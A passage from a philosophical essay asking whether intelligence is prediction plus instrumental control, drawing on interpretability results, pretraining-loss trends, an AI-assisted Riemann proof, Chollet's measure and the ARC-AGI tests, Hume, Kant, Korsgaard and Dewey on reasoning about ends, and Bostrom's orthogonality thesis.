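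*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) gave a more direct reply, tracing the failure to the design of the network. The original network treated positions as separate tokens, like words, so it had to learn from scratch that neighbouring positions are close together. When the network predicted continuous coordinates instead, and trained on slightly noisy histories so that small errors did not build up, it learned to fit proper ellipses, as Kepler had. When the network then saw only the most recent positions, which were too few to fit a whole ellipse, it developed an internal representation of the forces.

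So training on prediction can produce Newton's kind of model as well as Kepler's, and the orbit experiment does not show a limit of prediction itself. However, the researchers knew which restriction would help because they already knew the physics, while Newton had to work out for himself that the recent past was enough to predict an orbit.

### Looking for a model inside the network

Other researchers have looked inside networks for models of what generates their data. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They could read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity so that it represented a disc as the other colour, the network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. This suggests that the network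 used its model of the board to predict moves, whereas Richens and colleagues' theorem left open whether an agent uses its world model.

Researchers at Anthropic reported a similar result in 2025 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated internal features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". The replacement would not have changed the answer in this way if the model had relied only on a stored association between "Dallas" and "Austin".

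Such models can still be incomplete. When Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to Othello, networks tended to treat different boards as the same if the same next moves were legal on them. Their training had rewarded them only for knowing which moves were legal. A network seems to learn only as much about the source of its data as its predictions require. That may be a great deal for human text and very little for an ellipse.

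### Prediction loss and ability

If prediction is central to intelligence, AI systems should become more capable as their predictions improve. Until recently, outsiders had few figures from the leading companies to check this against. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports measurements of the company's base models, which have been trained only to predict the next word (pretraining). He believes that the many techniques of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

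In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses log-perplexity, the average prediction loss per token, calculated with natural rather than base-2 logarithms. A log-perplexity of 0.7 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one half.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the published figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on OpenAI code that they had not seen in training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the right token used to grow by 2 per cent a year and now grows by 17 per cent a year.

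The reason for the change is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but notes that the test set was small.

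Periods when prediction loss barely falls are a better test of the claim that intelligence is prediction than periods when it falls quickly. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years in which OpenAI's models became far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

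Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks the attempts, for example by running tests on the model's code. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. This trains the model in instrumental control, with the goal set from outside. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's response to OpenAI, that pretraining loss does not reflect any of this training.

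In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress happens without better pretraining by comparing open-weight reasoning models whose base models were equally good. Their capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Roughly half of the progress therefore came from something other than a lower loss, though Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for leading companies' closed models.

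An important improvement can also barely change the loss, because loss is averaged over every token. Suppose a model is predicting a 1,000-token calculation and gives the one decisive digit a probability of only 1 in 1,000. That mistake adds about 10 bits to the total loss, or 0.01 bits per token. A model that makes this mistake will still have a lower loss than one that gets the digit right if its predictions of the other tokens are better by more than 0.01 bits per token.

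In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki describes the training of reasoning models as "unlocking" an ability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought. On this view, reward draws out intelligence that the model has already acquired by learning to predict. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and later training as giving the model access to it.

This is plausible up to a point, since nobody trains a leading model by reward without pretraining it first. But whether an ability is "already there" in the base model is a matter of degree. A base model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, including every correct proof, and so does a program that types characters at random. The claim is informative only if the base model would find the answer in a realistic number of attempts. If training by reward turns a hopeless search into a feasible one, it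 is partly responsible for the ability.

The benefit of training with reward may also depend on where developers apply it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time that developers introduced reasoning models, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer together. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure came from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions.

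### A proof that no one can read

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a very tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge began with an easier version of the problem and steered the search towards a setting where he might combine two ideas. He says Claude made a decisive suggestion near the end. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that the community that maintains Lean's mathematical library has "full confidence" in the proof.

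No one could have stored this proof in advance, because nobody had one for 167 years. Block objected that his machine's cleverness belongs to its programmers, but that objection does not apply here. He expressly allowed that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence. Because Alpöge took part in the search, however, the proof measures what a mathematician and Claude can do together.

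It is less clear whether anyone understands the result. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians usually want a proof to explain why a theorem is true, and so far this one only establishes that it is. Claude may understand the reasons but be unable to state them briefly, or it may have worked through millions of small steps without any overview. The orbit experiment suggests that we could find out by testing whether Claude can apply the proof's main ideas to a different kind of problem.

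### What a defender and a critic can infer

A defender of the identity claim can fairly say that developers trained systems to predict and then to earn rewards, and broad abilities followed, including original mathematics. No one had to build a separate faculty of understanding. Anyone who still thinks such a faculty is missing would need to name a task that depends on it, and there are now far fewer candidates.

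However, the record supports prediction and control together, and gives little support to prediction alone. Training may also produce understanding as a means to better predictions, in the way that Li's network came to represent a board, and that understanding may explain the systems' abilities. The record doesn't rule this out, and the defender needs to, because these systems' intelligence would then be a result of learning to predict rather than prediction itself.

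A critic can fairly infer that neither good behaviour nor a low loss proves understanding, since Block's machine behaves well without understanding and the orbit network reached a low loss without it. But one small network doesn't show that large models understand nothing. The critic has a better point about the kind of success on record, which is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Alpöge and Claude could use Lean to check whether each step was valid, but not to judge whether the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving. Mathematicians had decided long before that it was.

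## Is intelligence what a system can do, or how efficiently it learns?

Block objected that his lookup machine only repeats its programmers' cleverness. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) makes a similar complaint about AI research in general. He argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with programming or data.

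When an engineer studies a puzzle and writes a program to solve it, the program's skill comes from the engineer's work. In Chollet's view, the program is no more intelligent than the paper on which someone writes down a proof. Skill can also come from data, through a method as simple as storing the right move for a huge number of situations and using the nearest match when a new one comes up. With enough data, such a table could master any video game and still be useless at a different one. OpenAI Five, a system for playing Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

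A person's skill at chess is better evidence of intelligence, since nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have been good at learning. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how little built-in knowledge and practice a system needs to become good at unfamiliar tasks.

### The parts of Chollet's measure

Chollet's measure has four parts:

- **Scope** is the range of tasks on which someone compares the systems. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for all computable environments and proposes tasks that matter to humans, because human intelligence is itself specialised. People easily find a nearly shortest route through a small set of points, for example, but when they look for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule.
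- **Priors** are what the system knows about the task at the start, whether from evolution or from engineers.
- **Experience** is the relevant information that the system receives while it learns.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how much of a good solution the system has to work out beyond what its priors and practice contain.

In outline, a system that reaches the required skill at a task scores

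generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and Chollet averages this over the tasks in the scope, giving more weight to the more valuable ones. Each quantity is a proportion of the information in the solution. Suppose that two learners have priors of 0.2 and face a difficulty of 0.4. One needs experience of 0.4 and scores 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The other has to receive the same clues many times, so its experience adds up to 1.8 and it scores 0.4/2, or 0.2. If engineers build 90 per cent of the solution into a third system, at most 0.1 is left for it to work out, so it scores no more than 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, however well it performs.

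These quantities rely on Kolmogorov complexity, so no program can compute them exactly, and like universal intelligence, they depend on a reference machine. Chollet presents the definition as a guide for research and says it is not the "one true" definition. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence.

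### Adaptation and ability profiles

Wang also focuses on learning. He defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, meaning that the system has limited computing power, must respond in real time, and may face tasks nobody prepared it for. A taxi driver taking a late passenger through an unfamiliar city is in this position, but a route planner with a complete map and unlimited time is not. AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure but is not intelligent by Wang's definition. Wang thus includes limited computation in his definition of intelligence, whereas Chollet's formula counts only information. The drawback is that Wang's definition provides no score for comparing two systems that both adapt.

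In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues return to measuring what a system can do. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. They take ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, and storing long-term memories, and give each a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60 per cent, with almost nothing for long-term memory storage. The scores for each ability are more informative than the total, since an AI could score 90 per cent overall and still be unable to store long-term memories.

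Chollet would leave out several of these abilities. He argues that tests of general intelligence in AI should exclude acquired abilities such as reading and writing, because a system that learns efficiently can pick them up. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) includes learning as one of many abilities and divides it into kinds, such as forming concepts, learning from rewards and learning by watching others. A profile can therefore include learning, but a system still gets credit for knowledge regardless of how much data its developers needed to instil it. An employer may care only about what the system knows, but Chollet's question of how efficiently it learns is more useful to someone who wants to know how it will cope with a new job.

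### Games with no instructions

Chollet published his definition with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge that psychologists think humans are born with, such as that objects persist. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison 2024).

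A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The top score in that year's competition was 24 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the next competition scored 91.25 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or how to win. The designers also tried to make every game new. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

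The score depends on the number of actions. If a typical successful human takes h actions to finish a level on first contact and the AI takes a, the AI scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap slightly above the human standard. An AI that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 would get 1 per cent. In official tests, the run stops at five times the human number of actions. Later levels count for more because a player can sometimes pass the first one by luck.

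ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve all the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human standard comes only from people who completed the level, so it is higher than the average person's performance.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1 per cent in May. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent, a score that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with a different one.

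### What the two setups change

A language model that plays a game receives a new request at every turn. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes in its visible reply and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol had used the standard setup. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent in that same setup. Constantin also notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none", far more than it achieved with maximum effort in the standard setup.

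This shows that memory matters a great deal, but not that the software played the games, since the adapter contains no advice about them. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the same two features had tripled Sol's score, though Sol remained far behind Astra. Software tailored to particular games is closer to what Chollet calls buying skill. With one such package, Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at zero on another.

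ARC Prize keeps the standard setup to treat every company's model alike, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Scores with the adapter are arguably fairer to compare with people's scores, since people did not have to forget their reasoning between moves. Faisal reports that in December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the adapter and 70.3 per cent without it, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2 per cent.

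With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to continue to distinguish humans from AI. The organisation, which Chollet co-founded, calls the result a major milestone but is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world.

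### What an action count leaves out

Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience, but the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions in the game. It leaves out the enormous amount of text and practice used to train Astra. In 2019 Chollet wrote that such a test should not be used for systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes, and Astra certainly knows more than an infant does about objects and space. So the result shows that Astra needs little new experience to learn a game, but not that it has used all its experience efficiently.

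The adults in the human tests had decades of experience too, and many had probably played video games. ARC Prize responds by using games so new that earlier practice gives little direct help. That works only if developers have not trained their models on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that this kind of training had already inflated scores on the two earlier tests. Gemini 3, for instance, used ARC's code for colours in its reasoning although nobody had told it what the code was.

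The score also doesn't count thinking, since a model can reason for any length of time between actions. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted and $5 more per game completed, and it estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. Astra was more efficient than people in actions but much less efficient in money. As with McCane's measure, the ranking depends on which resource someone chooses to count, and Wang's emphasis on limited resources would favour a different choice from the score's.

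Other researchers question whether the tests show that a system has acquired a skill. *PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that infers a rule in ARC-AGI-1 can reuse it in closely related problems. *Continual-ARC* (2026) criticises ARC for measuring learning only within a single episode, and proposes a long stream of tasks instead. After the stream, the researchers stop the system from learning and test it on new examples of tasks it has met and on 100 tasks it hasn't. A system that had only memorised the earlier tasks should do much worse on the unfamiliar tasks.

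*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a further worry, that the tests measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Some results support this. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, far above the previous year's winning score on the private set, and nobody would call it generally intelligent. Chollet can reply that a high score in a narrow scope is only narrow intelligence. But then a test must have a wide scope before success on it is much evidence of general intelligence.

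### A separate ability or a better measure?

Learning efficiency could be something beyond prediction and control, or a better way to measure them. Astra's play supports the second view. Astra turned each game into a compact symbolic model, with notes in its own shorthand about where objects were, how they interacted and which actions should come next. When ARC Prize let it write and run code, it wrote separate programs for a maze game to find routes, fight guards and predict the movements of patrols. Another program checked the predictions against what happened.

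*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a very different agent that works in a similar way. It scored 75.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. It tries short series of actions to test its guesses about the rules, then records which guesses it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a system with no neural network. It searches for short programs that fit the examples, much as Solomonoff's predictor favours short programs, and solves 13.33 per cent of ARC-AGI-2's public tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. In all these cases, learning a task efficiently consists in quickly finding a model that predicts well and using it to succeed.

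A supporter of Chollet can answer that an ability differs from the speed at which it grows. Suppose two people speak equally good French, but one took a year to learn it and the other took ten. Most people would call the faster learner more gifted. A defender of the identity claim can reply that they would say so because they expect the faster learner to pick up Spanish faster too, which is a difference in future success. If the two would learn everything else equally fast from now on, it is hard to see what extra intelligence the faster learner still has. This reply is convincing, but it requires the defender to count success in unfamiliar environments, as Legg and Hutter do, and not just skill at familiar tasks.

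In 2019 Chollet compared the neural networks of the time to lookup tables that return the nearest match, though he allowed that later methods might generalise better. Later methods now do, mainly because of the same training on prediction and reward, so efficient learning does not seem to need anything beyond that training either. It is less clear whether invention does. ARC Prize wants to test invention next with ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, which will include tasks that require new ideas.

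ARC-AGI-3 still tests instrumental control, although its designers list "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests. Players have to work out the goal for themselves by predicting which state of the grid will end the level, and this takes more intelligence than following a stated goal. But the official instructions tell the model that its goal is to win, and the designers have already decided what counts as winning, so the player has to discover someone else's goal without judging whether it is any good. A player who decided that a game was not worth finishing would get no credit for the remaining levels.

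## Can reason judge ends as well as means?

ARC-AGI-3 defines what counts as winning, but Ruth, an imaginary 64-year-old teacher who wants a good retirement, has to decide for herself what would count as one. She is thinking of selling her flat in the city and buying a cottage by the sea. Prediction and instrumental control would help her forecast her pension and find the cheapest way to move. Philosophers have argued for almost three centuries about whether reasoning can also help her decide what to want. If it can, and if doing this well is part of intelligence, then intelligence is more than prediction and instrumental control.

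### Hume's two arguments

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that reason alone never motivates action. Reason discovers what is true or false, but a truth affects what people do only if they care about something connected with it. If Ruth is considering a cottage and learns that the nearest hospital is 50 miles away, this will put her off only if she cares about her health. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

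Hume also argued that reason cannot condemn a preference. He thought that only something capable of being false could conflict with reason, and that a desire, unlike a belief, does not represent the world and so cannot be true or false. He therefore accepted that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch a finger is not being unreasonable. Ruth's wish for the cottage is open to criticism only if it depends on a mistake, such as believing that there is a hospital nearby. Even then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains, Hume held that strictly speaking the belief is at fault and not the wish. If Ruth knew all the facts and chose to spend twenty years alone with a slot machine, Hume could dislike her choice but could not call it contrary to reason.

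In *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), Elijah Millgram attacks the view that reason can judge only means. He explains that the view seems natural because it is hard to see what could support a conclusion about what to do except a goal or desire the person already has.

Hume's own version has trouble with an example from the philosopher John Broome. A man knows his hotel is on fire and that he must climb out of the window to survive. He intends to live, yet sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. None of his beliefs is false, but he is plainly irrational. Some scholars conclude that Hume doubted any action could be rational or irrational, and that he was not defending instrumental reason at all.

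### Rationality as coherence

Many modern philosophers explain the singing man's failure as a lack of coherence. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of a woman who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Intentions can be incoherent too. Suppose Ruth intends to retire at 65 and believes that she will do so only if she decides now to apply for her pension, but she doesn't decide to apply. She can restore coherence either by deciding to apply or by giving up her plan to retire then, and coherence alone does not favour either option.

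Decision theory applies this idea to all of a person's ends at once. Suppose Ruth thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of staying healthy. She values life in the cottage at 10 if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill, and life in the flat at 8 if she is healthy and 6 if she is ill. The cottage then has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and the flat has 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4, so she should choose the flat. If she valued healthy life in the cottage at 11 instead, its expected value would be 7.7 and she should choose the cottage. A decision theorist can work out what follows from either number but cannot say which one Ruth ought to have. The theorist can still object if she prefers the cottage to the flat, the flat to a cruise ship and the cruise ship to the cottage, because no set of values could produce all three preferences.

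Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, point out that this approach lets Humeans criticise individual ends. Humeans can tell Ruth that the slot machine would make her lose friendships she cares about more. This makes the Humean view much more plausible, because much ordinary advice about what to want works this way.

It is less clear that the approach stays neutral about ends. Korsgaard (1999) argues in *The Myth of Egoism* that a rule about taking means to ends does not tell anyone to prefer the greatest total satisfaction to satisfying one strong desire. Maximizing the total may require Ruth to give up the cottage entirely, and anyone who says she should is treating total satisfaction as a good worth preferring. Wallace and Kiesewetter also ask why Ruth would have to count the desires she will have at 85, which she doesn't share now, but not other people's desires. A Humean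 can avoid this question by counting only present desires, which for most people include some concern for their own future. But then a person who cares nothing about old age makes no error of reason by failing to save for it.

### Kant's unconditional commands

Immanuel Kant argued in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that reason requires people to take the means to their ends, but also requires more than this. "If you want to retire at 65, apply for your pension now" is a hypothetical imperative, which no longer applies to someone who gives up the end. Kant thought its authority was easy to explain, because willing an end, unlike merely wishing for it, involves setting out to bring it about, and this already includes using the means. He thought reason also issues categorical imperatives, which apply to people whatever they want.

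Kant worked out by elimination what such a command could demand. It cannot depend on any end that only some people happen to have. Once we remove these ends, only the form of a law is left, which is that it holds for everyone. The command must therefore be to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow. Suppose Ruth can afford the cottage only if she borrows from her sister and promises to repay the money, knowing that she won't. If everyone short of money did this, nobody would believe such promises and her plan would fail, so she cannot will both the plan and its universal adoption.

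This example rules out a means, but Kant thought that reason also sets some ends. He argues that a man who neglects his talents and lives for pleasure cannot will this as a universal law, because a rational being necessarily wants its abilities to develop. A retirement of pure idleness would fail the same test.

A Humean will answer that Ruth can consistently want to lie to her sister while everyone else keeps their promises. She contradicts herself only if she already accepts that she must act on principles everyone could share, and Kant needs to show why she must accept this if she doesn't care about it. Philippa Foot added in 1972 that rules of etiquette also apply to people regardless of what they want, yet someone indifferent to etiquette may have no reason to obey them. So a command can be unconditional in form and still lack authority. Kant answers that a free will must give itself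 a law, since otherwise something outside it would determine what it does. Whether freedom requires such a law is the most disputed step in his theory. The argument about talents is weaker still, because a tired teacher may not share the end it assumes every rational being has.

### Korsgaard on the authority of means

Christine Korsgaard's best-known argument targets the one requirement that most Humeans accept. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, a paper first published in 1997, argues that nobody is under any requirement to take the means to their ends unless reason also requires some ends. Together with her 1999 lecture, the argument goes roughly like this:

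1. A requirement has to be something that people can violate. If Ruth could not fail to take the means to her ends, it would make no sense to tell her that she ought to.
2. Suppose an end is simply whatever a person wants most. Ruth says that she wants to be fit when she retires, but she never exercises. On this view, either she wants comfort more than fitness or she has made a mistake about what exercise does. In both cases she is doing what makes sense by her own lights, so she has violated nothing.
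3. To say that she is failing, we have to distinguish the end she has set herself from the desire that is strongest at the moment. She must still be committed to fitness while she lies on the sofa.
4. To be committed to an end in this way is to treat it as worth pursuing. If nothing made any end worth pursuing, Ruth could drop fitness whenever exercise became unpleasant, and no one could criticise her for it.
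5. The requirement to take the means therefore depends on standards for ends.

Korsgaard illustrates the second step with someone who mixes a martini with white vinegar, believing it to be vodka. This person is mistaken about a fact but not irrational. She adds that accurately predicting how people behave does not set a standard for how they should behave. Even if people reliably cried and stamped their feet when criticised, reason would not require them to.

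Wallace and Kiesewetter describe a related problem called bootstrapping. Suppose Ruth decides on a whim to spend her retirement counting the cars that pass her window. It would be strange if this decision, made for no reason, gave her a reason to buy a clicker.

A common reply is that Ruth is irrational only if she intends to count cars while refusing to do what counting requires. She can fix this by abandoning the project, so one can criticise her incoherence without approving of the project. This reply handles the clicker case well but doesn't explain why she should care about being coherent, and philosophers have no agreed answer. James Dreier has suggested that someone who never moved from having an end to taking the means to it could not respond to any reason, which would give instrumental reason a special status that moral principles lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects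 that even if people need this disposition to have reasons, it doesn't follow that all their reasons come from their desires.

In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay gives a more radical Humean reply, suggesting that there is no general rule of reason about means and ends, and that each requirement to pursue a means comes from the particular desire it serves. If so, there is no general rule whose authority Korsgaard can ask Humeans to explain. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* defends the less drastic view that there are genuine requirements to take means, and that these can exist without moral requirements.

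Even if Korsgaard is right, her conclusion is about whether people ought to take the means to an end, not about their ability to find those means. Someone who tells Ruth that she ought to exercise may be assuming that fitness is worth having, but a chess program can find a checkmate without treating checkmate as worth anything. People can be skilful in pursuing ends they think are bad, like an embezzler who plans brilliantly while believing that theft is wrong. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, calls this "cleverness" and uses it against Korsgaard's view that to will an end is to endorse it. The identity claim is compatible with her argument as long as it is a claim about skill.

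### Working out what a vague end consists in

Ruth's main difficulty is knowing what a good retirement would be, not how to get one. Unlike a thermostat, she has no setting to compare her situation with. Until she has a clearer idea of her goal, she cannot tell which actions would bring her closer to it.

Aurel Kolnai argued in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) that deliberation is really about ends. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* lists him among the few philosophers who hold that all genuinely practical reasoning concerns ends. Which train goes to the coast is a factual question, and someone with no interest in going there could answer it as well as Ruth. She has to deliberate when the means matter to her in their own right, for instance if the quickest way to pay for the cottage is to sell her mother's piano. She then has to weigh keeping the piano against being by the sea, and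 both are ends.

In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), David Wiggins developed a similar idea from Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about what is "towards" an end. Wiggins thought this included the things that an end consists of, as well as the tools and causes to which many readers had limited it. Ruth begins with a vague want. She considers one version of it, such as quiet days by the sea, and asks whether this would count as a good retirement and whether she could live that way. She notices that she has pictured herself alone, and that this troubles her. She then tries a version with a spare room for her grandchildren and some teaching, which makes her idea of the end more definite. She has no rule for deciding which features of her situation matter, and she may have to notice things she had never listed among her concerns.

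Humeans have two good replies to this. One is that the parts of an end can count as means to it. Playing a particular bar is part of playing a sonata and also helps bring the performance about. Teaching on Tuesdays might likewise be a means to a good retirement by being part of one. Bernard Williams, who held that all of a person's reasons depend on motives they already have, accepted this kind of reasoning and gave the example of deciding what would make for an entertaining evening. The other reply is that Ruth is finding out what she wanted all along. If so, she is predicting her own reactions, and a system with enough information about her might predict them better than she can.

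The second reply works for some cases. If Ruth has always been miserable when alone, she can discover this about herself as she might discover an allergy. But Korsgaard rejects the general assumption that deliberation uncovers a person's "real" desires, because deliberation aims to settle what one ought to want, not to describe one's psychology. Ruth's original want may also have been too vague to determine an answer. If she would be content after a year in the cottage and equally content after a year of teaching in the city, an accurate forecast of both would still leave her to choose between them.

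The first reply accounts for more cases, but it broadens the idea of a means. Engineers who build a system for instrumental control usually have to supply a test of success. If working out that test counts as part of finding the means, "instrumental control" includes much of what people call judgement, and the claim that intelligence is prediction and instrumental control rules out less.

### Dewey on ends and their costs

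In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), John Dewey argued that people work out their ends and means together, rather than fixing their ends first and then looking for means. He thought that a desire arises when something is wrong or lacking, and that an end is a proposal for putting it right. The proposal needs testing, like a scientific hypothesis. A person tests it by examining what it would require and what else would follow, and what they learn may change the end. No end is final, because any end they reach becomes a condition of what they do next.

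Dewey takes his illustration from a comic essay by Charles Lamb. A house burns down by accident with pigs inside, and people discover that the roasted pigs taste delicious. They then start building houses around pigs and burning the houses down whenever they want roast pork. This is absurd only because it destroys a house for each meal, so someone who judged the end entirely apart from the means could find nothing wrong with it.

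Ruth might discover that she could buy the cottage only by working five more years and moving away from her grandchildren. Or she might rent it for a winter and find that the sea bores her after a fortnight and that the best part of her week is helping at the village school. She had thought her life lacked quiet, but now she thinks it lacks people who need her.

Decision theorists can describe much of this without giving up Hume's view. Losing time with her grandchildren counts against the cottage because she loves them, and the people in Lamb's story had other uses for their houses. The winter by the sea gives Ruth information, which decision theorists normally value by how much it improves later choices. The change in what she values is harder to describe. If she did not care about being needed until she had tried it, a Humean has to say that experience caused the new desire and that she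 did not reason her way to it. Dewey would reply that she had a problem, tried a solution, and learned from the result, which is how people reason about everything else.

The mathematics of decision theory doesn't settle whether reason can judge ends. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who finds it puzzling that writers on decision theory have neglected the possibility of updating a utility function, the list of values that a person attaches to outcomes. The formal theory allows someone to revise these values while keeping their probabilities fixed. But it contains no rule for revising values well, comparable to Bayes's rule for probabilities. A Humean can say that no such rule exists, because one set of values can be better than another only by the standards of some further desire.

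### The orthogonality thesis

The same dispute affects how dangerous we should expect very capable AI to be. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) put forward the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. On this view, a machine far more intelligent than any human might have no final goal except to make paperclips or count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom allows for some exceptions: a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal.

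The thesis relies on an instrumental sense of intelligence, which Bostrom defines as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition is very close to the identity claim, but he adopts it as a working definition and separates it from rationality. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would schedule an agonising operation for a Tuesday to avoid a slight headache on a Wednesday, and regret it when Tuesday came. Parfit called such a preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on whether it is irrational, but says that the man could still plan superbly and so be highly intelligent.

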